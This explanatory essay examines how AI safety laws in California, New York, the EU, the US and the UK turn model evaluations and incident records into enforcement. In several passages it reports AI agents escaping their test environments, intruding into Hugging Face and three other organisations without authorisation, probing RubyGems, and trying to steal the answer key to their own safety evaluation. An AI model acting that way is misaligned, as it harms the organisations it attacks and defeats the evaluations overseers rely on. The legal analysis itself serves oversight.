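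A reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the ban rewards companies for avoiding the subject of catastrophic risk. The good-faith exception weakens that incentive but does not remove it. A large developer can't stay completely silent, because it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a new frontier model. But the law does not explicitly require a summary to include the number of attempts. A developer could leave out that number, which readers most need to interpret "no successes", and an enforcer would still have to show that the summary was misleading.

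The same results could matter differently under the duty to follow a safety framework. If the developer promised extra safeguards once a model "can" carry out the attack, the three successes show that the model had crossed the threshold, whatever the developer's own test found. If the promise applies only when "our evaluations show" the ability, the ten failures in the developer's test may mean that it never had to add the safeguards. The enforcer would then have to look for a promise about the quality of those evaluations, such as a commitment to thorough elicitation.

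The three successes would not require an incident report, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived no one. The real attack on Hugging Face was much more serious, but it also fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. The Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) describes an intrusion lasting several days in which OpenAI's agent took more than 17,000 actions, trying to steal the answer key to its own safety evaluation. Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and stealing an answer key causes none of these. Legislators had narrowed some of those categories to events that cause harm. The deception category has no such limit, but an enforcer using it would have to show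 that the agent deceived OpenAI and that this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

### What a record of events can establish

To investigate an incident, an enforcer needs records of what the AI agents did, but even a log with thousands of entries may leave out the fact that matters legally. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a criterion for whether a record can support a yes-or-no finding about specific events, such as whether protected data left a company's systems. Under this criterion, the record must classify the events in the law's terms and include the relation between them that determines the answer.

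In Janssen's formal version, a record E answers a question D if some procedure f can take E and return the correct answer to D. If two different chains of events would leave identical records, but only one breaks the law, no procedure can recover the answer from the record, however well it is protected against tampering.

Janssen's main example involves two AI agents in the same organisation. Agent A may read a "deal room" that holds confidential information about a transaction, and Agent B may send messages to a trading desk. The organisation must keep the deal room's information away from the traders. An ordinary log would show that A read a file and B sent a message, when each happened, and that both were allowed. It would look the same whether or not B's message contained anything that A had read.

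To show whether the barrier held, the record must label the deal room as a restricted source and the trading desk as a place where its information may not go. It must also trace whether the message drew on the file. Without the trace, an investigator would know only that both events happened. The labels are needed to show that the rule applied to any information that moved.

Applying California's deception category requires a similarly detailed record. Investigators would have to establish which of the model's actions were deceptive, which controls those actions defeated, and whether the developer had designed the test to provoke them. They could not establish any of this from a count of 17,000 actions. An ordinary log also doesn't show whether a person could have stopped the agents, since that depends on who had the authority to intervene and how much time they had.

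Janssen's criterion is necessary but not sufficient. A record can meet it and still be incomplete or dishonest, and an engineer may have given an event the wrong legal label. Some information also moves in ways that the record can't capture, such as inside a model or when a person copies it from one screen to another. The criterion excludes statistical properties, so it can't help an enforcer decide what three successes in 20 runs imply about a model's success rate, but it could apply to whether the model completed the attack in a particular run.

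The argument is convincing partly because its claim is so modest, namely that nobody can recover from a record a fact that it leaves out. It is still uncertain how often real records have this problem, and whether experts can fill the gaps from other knowledge. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts answer the same questions. One panel gets an ordinary log, another gets the log plus a trace of where information came from, and the third gets a record with both the trace and the legal labels. If the panel with the ordinary log did as well as the panel with the fullest record, the criterion would be false or trivial in that setting. Janssen has not yet reported results.

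### How far public benchmarks cover the legal risks

Developers often publish their models' scores on general benchmarks, but those scores may have little to do with the risks a law covers. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the EU Code of Practice. The Code lists 13 capabilities relevant to systemic risk, such as offensive cyber ability, and nine "propensities", meaning ways a model tends to behave.

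Prandi and colleagues reviewed the public documents of five leading developers and chose five benchmarks from them. They added a sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, which is newer and harder. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities each tested, and three AI models then labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers used Gemini to label the full set.

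| Capability in the Code | Questions that test it, out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Offensive cyber ability | 31 |
| CBRN knowledge and reasoning | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

More than half of the questions tested a tendency to hallucinate, meaning to present false information as fact. Many did so only incidentally, because Prandi and colleagues counted ordinary factual questions that a model might get wrong. When they grouped the labels under the Code's four systemic risks, harmful manipulation had 88.2% coverage, CBRN risks 1.7%, cyber offence 0.8% and loss of control 0.4%. The Code does not specify which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk, so these figures depend on the researchers' judgement. The manipulation figure is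 especially generous because it includes all the questions on hallucination and social bias, while only 642 questions tested manipulation or persuasion directly.

The study is good evidence that an enforcer should not accept high scores on general benchmarks as proof that a developer assessed systemic risks, but much weaker evidence that nobody tests for those risks. Its six benchmarks include no specialised tests of dangerous capabilities, though the researchers' own survey found OpenAI and Anthropic using one from SecureBio. The UK institute's cyber suite alone has 95 tasks, about three times the 31 cyber questions in the study's whole collection.

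The collection is also dated. MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on 57 subjects, supplied 59% of it. El Filali and Bedar describe MMLU as "effectively solved" by frontier models and argue that evaluators need harder tests of how AI agents behave over many steps. Cyber ranges such as Zero Energy are tests of this kind. They reduce the gap for cyber offence but help little with manipulation or biological weapons, so an enforcer still has to check separately whether the tests cover each risk.

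### Fixed numbers or open standards

Legislators can define a duty with a number or with a standard that someone has to interpret. California uses numbers to decide which companies its law covers. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that bring it under the systemic-risk rules if training took more than 10^25 operations. An official can apply rules like these from company records, without understanding what the model can do. A developer can also work out before training begins whether the law will apply.

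But computing power is only a rough proxy for danger. A smaller model might perform better on a cyber range than a larger one, yet its developer would escape California's framework duty if the company's revenue fell below the threshold. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and require further laws. It also told the state's Department of Technology to review annually, starting by 1 January 2027, the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers covered. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a definition applies, which would help enforcers who don't want to rely on a developer's own account.

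A legislature could instead set a threshold for the ability itself, for example by requiring safeguards for any model that succeeds in more than 10% of simulated attacks. The two tests would not settle whether the model had crossed that threshold. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time, and would succeed at least three times in 20 about 32% of the time. The law would also have to specify the number of attempts, how to elicit the ability and how much uncertainty to allow. Developers could then train towards the chosen test, and harder attacks might soon make it a poor measure of danger.

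Open standards such as "state of the art" don't go out of date in the same way. If evaluators find that better tools make a model far more capable, an enforcer can argue that a developer should have used those tools. But the developer may not know in advance how much testing is enough, and a lay official can't judge this without expert help. El Filali and Bedar note that the EU's approach leaves developers to define proper evaluation while specialists still disagree about it.

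Numerical thresholds work best for facts that company records can settle, such as revenue or the hours between discovering an incident and reporting it. Deciding whether a risk is catastrophic takes more judgement, and a fixed score would only hide that. The state laws try to limit the uncertainty by requiring each developer to write down its own thresholds and then holding it to them. This gives an enforcer something specific to check, but it also gives developers a reason to write vague promises, which are harder to break. New York's wording may discourage this a little because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them.

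## How the European Union turns evaluations into decisions

The European Commission can test an AI model, conclude that its developer broke the law, and impose the fine itself, whereas California's attorney general has to persuade a court. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Its first major cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is uncertain whether the AI Act covers what those companies did.

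### From an alert to a fine

In the earlier example, a developer's model failed a simulated attack ten times, while an outside evaluator recorded three successes in 20 attempts. Suppose the developer sells the model in the EU and has told the AI Office that it poses no serious cyber risk.

The outside evaluator's result might first reach the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts whom the European Commission recruited to advise the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk rules. A simple majority of the panel must agree, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard, and three successes in 20 might meet it if the simulated network was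 realistic.

Specialists write the alert for officials, but Article 90 requires little in it. The panel must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts, give its reasons and add anything else it considers relevant. The article does not mention the number of attempts, the elicitation method or the uncertainty of the results, so officials will learn about these only if the panel includes them. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, and it can start an inquiry without one.

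The Commission would normally begin by requesting documents under Article 91, which covers the records that developers must keep under the Act and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. In this case it would want the test plan, the results of every run and any warnings from staff. In its request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The developer's lawyers can reply, but the developer remains responsible for what they write. The AI Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before the Commission sends the request.

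If the documents are insufficient to assess compliance, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92. It can also run tests to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. A compliance test might check whether a competent tester would have found the ability that the developer missed, while to assess the risk, the office would want a better estimate of how often the attack works. If the model succeeded in 30 of 200 new attempts, the estimate would still be 15%, but the 95% confidence interval would narrow from 3–38% to about 10–21%.

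The Commission can then request measures under Article 93, and a developer that ignores the request can face a fine. The Commission can tell the developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright. It can also tell the developer to take measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The outside evaluator's three successes would not meet that condition unless the Commission had appointed the evaluator to run the test. Article 93 does not explicitly require an evaluation for the more drastic step of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, though the Commission would still have to show that the step was necessary and appropriate.

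A developer may be able to avoid such an order by offering to reduce the risk. The Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The three successes would show that the developer had underestimated its model but not that it had been careless, so the Commission would need to argue that a competent developer would have run more than ten attempts or used better tools. The Commission must also send the developer its preliminary findings and consider the reply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover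 or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

The Commission can also fine a developer without proving that its model is dangerous. Refusing a request for information, giving a misleading answer or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", as Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin put it in The Next Web. Article 101 applies the 3% limit to these failures too, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover. These breaches are probably the easiest for a non-specialist to prove, because the main evidence is the Commission's request and the developer's answer.

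### How a test becomes a case file

If the Commission relies on a test of a model, the developer's lawyers may argue that the testers had too little access to the model or that the developer had no fair chance to check the testers' work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains detailed rules on both points.

The Commission can demand all the access that the developer's own employees have, and more if the evaluation requires it. This can include the model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its state during a test. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. As written, these powers allow at least as much access to the model as the fullest level that Charnock and colleagues propose for outside evaluators.

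The Commission can also order the developer to disable logging of what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. Otherwise the developer might see the test questions and train a later model to answer them. But the developer would then have no record of its own, so both sides would have to rely on the Commission's records in any later dispute about how many attempts the testers made or which tools they used.

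The Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It must also make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence suggests a breach at first sight. Even an alarming test result may therefore not be enough. If a model broke into a well-defended network in 12 of 12 attempts, the Commission would still need evidence that its developer had, for example, failed to assess the risk.

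The developer has no right to see the Commission's file until it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer has named in advance can see the unredacted file, and they are not allowed to share it with the developer. The engineers who know the model best may therefore never see some of the evidence about it, and an outside expert will have to find any mistakes in the confidential parts without asking those engineers about them.

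Even these experts have no right to see the internal documents of the Commission or the Scientific Panel. The regulation does not specify whether transcripts of the Commission's own tests count as internal. This could matter a great deal, because a developer can't check a success rate without knowing about both the failed and the successful attempts.

The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. Test logs and other evidence can go in annexes, which don't count towards the limit if they are proportionate. Twenty-one days include about 15 working days, which is little time to repeat a difficult test. Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 working days for an outside evaluator with only basic access. The developer can ask for an extension, but the Commission may disregard anything that arrives late.

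Test results may also need to remain usable for years. The Commission has five years after the conduct at issue ends to impose a fine, and this period restarts whenever it requests information or access to a model, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. It can also reopen a closed case if the developer supplied misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times, so someone needs to keep the exact version the evaluators tested.

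### The first investigations

In the summer of 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the Commission was already in talks with both companies on 31 July, two days before its powers took effect.

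Until then, the Commission had depended on developers' cooperation. It had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had said the AI Office would use its new powers to get access if necessary, IAPP reported.

OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack in late August. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal team had noticed models reaching the internet in May. A monitoring tool raised another alert in June, but staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI accepted that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. If the Commission had to prove negligence, this timeline would probably be more useful than any measurement of the models' hacking ability.

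The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. All were titled "Simple request for information", but developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

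In October, news emerged that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient. Virkkunen said that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU. If the answers don't allow it to assess compliance, it will have one of the two grounds for evaluating the models itself.

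On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not accused either company of a breach. Even if the investigations go ahead, a fine may be a long way off. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months of gaining powers over large online platforms under another law, the Digital Services Act, but that its early cases under that law produced no fines in the first year.

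### What developers have to report

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face, but the Commission confirmed to Euractiv in September that the company had filed no formal report about an earlier incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Independent security researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted the registry in May, and said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the claim about the security flaw.

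A good log might show whether the agents tried to exploit the flaw, but not whether an attempt that caused no known damage is a "serious incident", which the Act defines mostly by harm. Euractiv describes the law as unclear about how severe an incident must be, and suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum.

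*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that developers had to report incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but that future incidents may fall outside the rules. OpenAI reported the incident, but it may have done so just to be safe, without agreeing that the law required it. The reporting duty also depends on whether the Act covers the model, and Constantin points out that the Act may not cover the OpenAI model most involved in the attack.

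### Does the Act cover models under test?

Lawyers who doubt that the Act applies point out that both companies were testing their models when the incidents happened. Article 2(8), reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Springlex (2024) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Companies as well as universities can rely on these exclusions. Recital 25, part of the Act's introductory explanation, presents Article 2(8) as covering both product development and science.

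Under Article 2, the AI Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market or puts it into service there. For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing them on the market. A company could therefore argue that it has never placed a model on the market if only its own staff can use it. OpenAI's case may be particularly strong because a research model that it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the attack, according to the company's report, cited in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

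Andrš nevertheless warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt just because they keep it in-house. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), from the evaluator Apollo Research, gives a detailed version of this argument, distinguishing between developing a model and using it inside the company. Under the Act, a developer can put an AI system into service by supplying it "for own use in the Union". On Pistillo's reading, the exemption for testing ends once staff start using a system for their work. A separate exemption, in Article 2(6), lasts longer, but it covers only systems and models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, so a model that also helps the legal department might not qualify.

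Pistillo accepts that this is an open question, and the argument has weak points. "Own use in the Union" may not describe an American company using a model at its headquarters. Pistillo also argues that the Act applies when people in the EU use an AI system's output. But both arguments concern AI systems, and the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply to general-purpose models, so the Commission would have to explain how using a system internally brings the model inside it under those duties.

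It could avoid that problem if one of the models was already on sale or went on sale later. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks also applies to models covered by the Act while they are being developed, before release. This may be the basis for the theory, described by Bloomberg's sources, that the incidents count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The companies might reply that they tested a different model from the one they sold.

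The Commission could also rely on the end of Article 2(8), which excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. An agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world, whatever its developer intended. But the developer could answer that it had planned a closed test, and that an accident did not make it a real-world test.

The exemption seems most likely to protect a model that a company never sold and used only for research. The Commission has a better case for regulating a model that the company was about to release, or one that staff in Europe already used for everyday work. California's law would raise less doubt because it explicitly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

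To determine whether the Act applies, the AI Office needs to know when each model went on sale, who used it before then, where those users were and what they used it for. Company records can answer those questions, but a court may still have to decide what "placed on the market" and "put into service" mean. The attacks already showed that the models could break into real organisations, and better test data would not show whether the Act applied. As in Janssen's argument about agents' logs, two models could produce identical test records even though the law covered only one of them.

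The Act's scope could determine whether the Commission can test a model. The Commission's power to demand access applies to general-purpose AI models, and the Act's definition excludes research models that are not yet on the market. A developer could refuse access to such a model on those grounds, but it would risk a fine for blocking the evaluation if a court disagreed.

The Commission could clarify the exemption in guidance. It says companies and other interested parties have already asked it to do so, but their requests focus on areas such as pre-clinical research and medical products. A court might not rule on the exemption either, because the Commission could close the cases by accepting binding commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic to contain their models better. That could make future tests safer, but the next developer whose model escaped during a test could raise the same objection.

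## Enforcers in the United States and the United Kingdom

The European Commission can demand an AI model, test it and fine its developer. In the United States and the United Kingdom, those powers are split among different bodies, and some may belong to no one. CAISI and AISI, the two governments' testing institutes, can't fine a developer or force it to hand over a model. State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and sector regulators can investigate companies and take action against them, but they do little testing of their own. If CAISI or AISI found that a model could carry out an attack its developer had called impossible, the result would still have to reach an authority that could act on it.

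| Source of the information | Who might act on it | Route |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's tests | US national security agencies | A taskforce of experts from several agencies |
| CAISI's tests | FTC and state attorneys general | No announced referral procedure; they can read published results or demand records from the developer |
| AISI's tests | UK regulators | No frontier AI law that requires a referral; they can read published results |
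| A developer's incident report | California's attorney general | The Office of Emergency Services receives the report and may pass it on |
| A developer's own safety staff | California's attorney general | Staff can report directly, with legal protection against retaliation |
| A developer's incident report | New York's attorney general | A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the report first |

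### Testing without the power to enforce

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The testing agreements are meant to encourage "voluntary product improvements" and to keep the government informed about what models can do. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which deals with national security. NIST does not describe a procedure for reporting results to the FTC or the states.

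It is especially hard for a state attorney general to get an unpublished result, because a state court generally can't force a federal agency to hand over its records. The attorney general can subpoena the developer instead, but has to know that the result exists. The developer may also have only a summary, since an institute has good reason to keep its test questions secret.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order is voluntary and gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports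 that the White House finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in September. In October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Enforcers may not have seen the framework, which would make it hard for them to hold developers to it.

AISI also relies on developers' goodwill. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI went 17 days without access, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Earlier that month Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK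 AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

Even when AISI gets access to a model and finds something alarming, no British authority has a frontier AI law to apply. A committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, made this point in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It wrote that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a developer disagree about a model's safety. It also found that developers had no duty to report incidents and that the government had no power to halt a release.

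British regulators can still use their general powers. The Competition and Markets Authority, for example, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. It might use an AISI result to show that a developer's advertising was false. But consumer law would be of little use if the developer had described a dangerous model accurately or not at all.

### What the states receive

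Under California's SB 53, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a developer's report must include the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A non-specialist could easily read such a report, but the developer does not have to attach logs or test results, so an investigator would need to request them to check the developer's account.

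The form also leaves the developer to decide whether an event meets the legal definition. If its lawyers decide it doesn't, the office may never learn of the event. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The summaries could be useful to an enforcer because they cover models that no customer has seen, but the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The office may pass incident reports to other state agencies, but the law does not require it to.

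The office's first annual report to the legislature is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The report must use anonymised, aggregated information, so it may show how many incidents the office reviewed without identifying the companies involved.

Employees can report directly to the attorney general. SB 53 protects staff who manage the risk of critical incidents if they reasonably believe that their employer is breaking the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Some of these employees run the tests and may know about unpublished results. The protection covers only employees, so an outside evaluator that has signed a confidentiality agreement can't rely on it.

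In New York, a new office within the Department of Financial Services will start receiving incident reports in January 2027, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it has long experience examining companies but much less examining AI models. Illinois also relies on its attorney general to enforce its law, and will add independent audits in 2028. Neither state's law had taken effect by early December 2026, so neither could have brought a case by then.

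### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

California's law had been in effect for about six weeks when the Midas Project complained about the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI blamed ambiguous wording in its framework, and the Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified it before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that a violation would be "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed.

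The attorney general's office told Fortune it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". News reports up to early December 2026 mention no investigation or penalty over that model, although an attorney general can investigate without announcing it. SB 53 gives a complainant no right to a decision or to sue, so the Midas Project could not force the state to decide what OpenAI's framework meant.

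In November, the California Attorney General's Office sued over the attack on Hugging Face. The head of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision, not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another law, so the state could still argue that SB 53 was breached. But the older laws also let it challenge conduct that fits none of SB 53's incident categories.

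They also give technical findings a different role. The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and still tested them in an environment they could escape from. OpenAI's own evaluations could help prove this, because a high score on a hacking test can show what the company knew before the attack.

Other states have also sued OpenAI, but their lawsuits have less to do with dangerous-capability tests. On 14 October eight attorneys general announced separate lawsuits that shared lawyers and long identical passages. Many of their claims resembled those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier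 Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). The FTC was also reportedly about to step up an investigation of OpenAI and other developers (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

### Two cases that began with a published number

Two smaller consumer-protection cases show how a measurement can become a legal matter, though neither involved a dangerous capability. In both, a company had advertised an accuracy figure for its product, and an enforcer concluded that the figure was probably wrong.

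Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI model had written a text, and claimed it was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing on general-purpose text had found an accuracy of just 53%, and one of the agency's directors compared the product to a coin toss. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) attributes the difference to the model behind the tool, which had learned to classify only academic writing, although Workado advertised the tool for many kinds of text and customers mostly submitted marketing material.

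The gap was so large that almost any fair test would have found it. In a test of only ten suitable texts, a tool that was really 98% accurate would get five or fewer right less than once in a million tries. The choice of texts mattered much more than their number, because a large test on academic essays could have missed the problem completely.

The FTC did not have to establish the tool's exact accuracy either. It alleged that Workado's claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked evidence for the claim when it made it. Lack of evidence is often the easiest of these to show, since investigators can ask the company for its evidence and check whether it supports the advertised claim.

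Workado settled. The order, which became final on 28 August 2025 according to the law firm FKKS, prohibits the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The evidence must be sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado must keep the evidence and post a description of it online within a day of making a claim. Each violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

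In the other case, Texas investigated Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two rates are equal, so a reader would need definitions of "critical" and "severe" to know whether the company was making one claim or two.

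A rate this low is difficult to confirm. By the same arithmetic that applies to failed attacks, a tester would need about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, but someone would have had to check each of those 300,000 against the patient's record. Disproving the claim could take far less work. Two or more severe errors in a random sample of 1,000 summaries would be strong evidence against it, because at the advertised rate only about one such sample in 20,000 would contain that many.

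Texas said its investigation had found the figures "likely inaccurate". Fierce Healthcare mentions no competing measurement by the state, and Pieces denied any wrongdoing. Under the 2024 settlement, the company paid no penalty but agreed to explain its performance figures more clearly and to warn customers about possible harm. The terms last five years, according to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024). Pieces then complained that the state's press release misrepresented the agreement. The Texas Attorney General had announced that the investigation "found that Pieces made deceptive claims", which sounds like a legal finding, although no court had ruled.

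These cases were easier than one about a dangerous capability because the companies had chosen a measure and advertised a result. The enforcers could compare that result with the evidence, without having to decide how accurate an AI detector ought to be or predict a disaster. The products were also already on sale, and testing them put nobody in danger.

An enforcer could take the same approach to a developer that wrote that its model "cannot" do something after ten failed attempts. The enforcer could argue that the evidence was too weak for the claim, and wouldn't need to measure the true success rate. This wouldn't work against a developer that had made no specific claim, which gives companies a reason to publish fewer numbers.

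### Financial supervisors and Mythos

Finance ministers and central bankers held crisis meetings about the first Mythos model because they feared that someone could use it to attack the financial system. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, thought it "serious enough to warrant the attention of all the finance ministers", Jones reports. Officials at these meetings did not have to decide whether Anthropic had broken a law. A bank supervisor can tell banks to fix software flaws faster or rehearse for an attack even if the evidence about a model is uncertain, because those precautions would be sensible anyway. A finding that evaluators "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability may therefore be enough to justify such instructions.

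Such instructions bind the banks, not the developer. Much of what supervisors tell individual banks is confidential, so outsiders can't easily see whether the meetings led to specific orders.

Financial supervisors have some power over technology companies that provide services to banks. The Bank Service Company Act lets US regulators examine the services that an outside company performs for a bank. In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability, which lets the Bank of England and the financial regulators set rules for the services it provides. An AI developer could come under either regime by selling to banks, but neither was designed for the risk that criminals might use a developer's model to attack a bank that had never bought it.

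The US government took action that directly affected Anthropic, using export controls rather than banking law. Jones reports that over the summer it banned exports of the earlier generation of Mythos after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass the model's guardrails, and that it later restored access. CAISI is part of the same department, but Jones does not attribute the ban to a CAISI test. This shows that a technical concern can quickly lead to a binding restriction when a government already has a suitable power. However, the ban only restricted who could use the model abroad and did not determine whether Anthropic had broken any safety law.

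### Should the testing institutes enforce?

The first argument for giving AISI or CAISI legal powers is that an institute that relies on goodwill for access may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result, because the developer could refuse to share its next model. Such an institute also can't compel a developer that disagrees with its findings to act. If the institute could issue orders itself, the people who understood the test would help write the decision, and less of the technical detail would be lost between the scientists and the lawyers.

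The main objection is that developers would cooperate less. They now give CAISI models without safeguards, and their engineers can explain how to get the best performance from those models. If a bad result could lead to a fine, the developer's lawyers would probably tell the engineers to answer only what the law required. A legal right to access the model would not fully replace the engineers' help, because an institute that elicits less of a model's ability is more likely to report that the model is safe.

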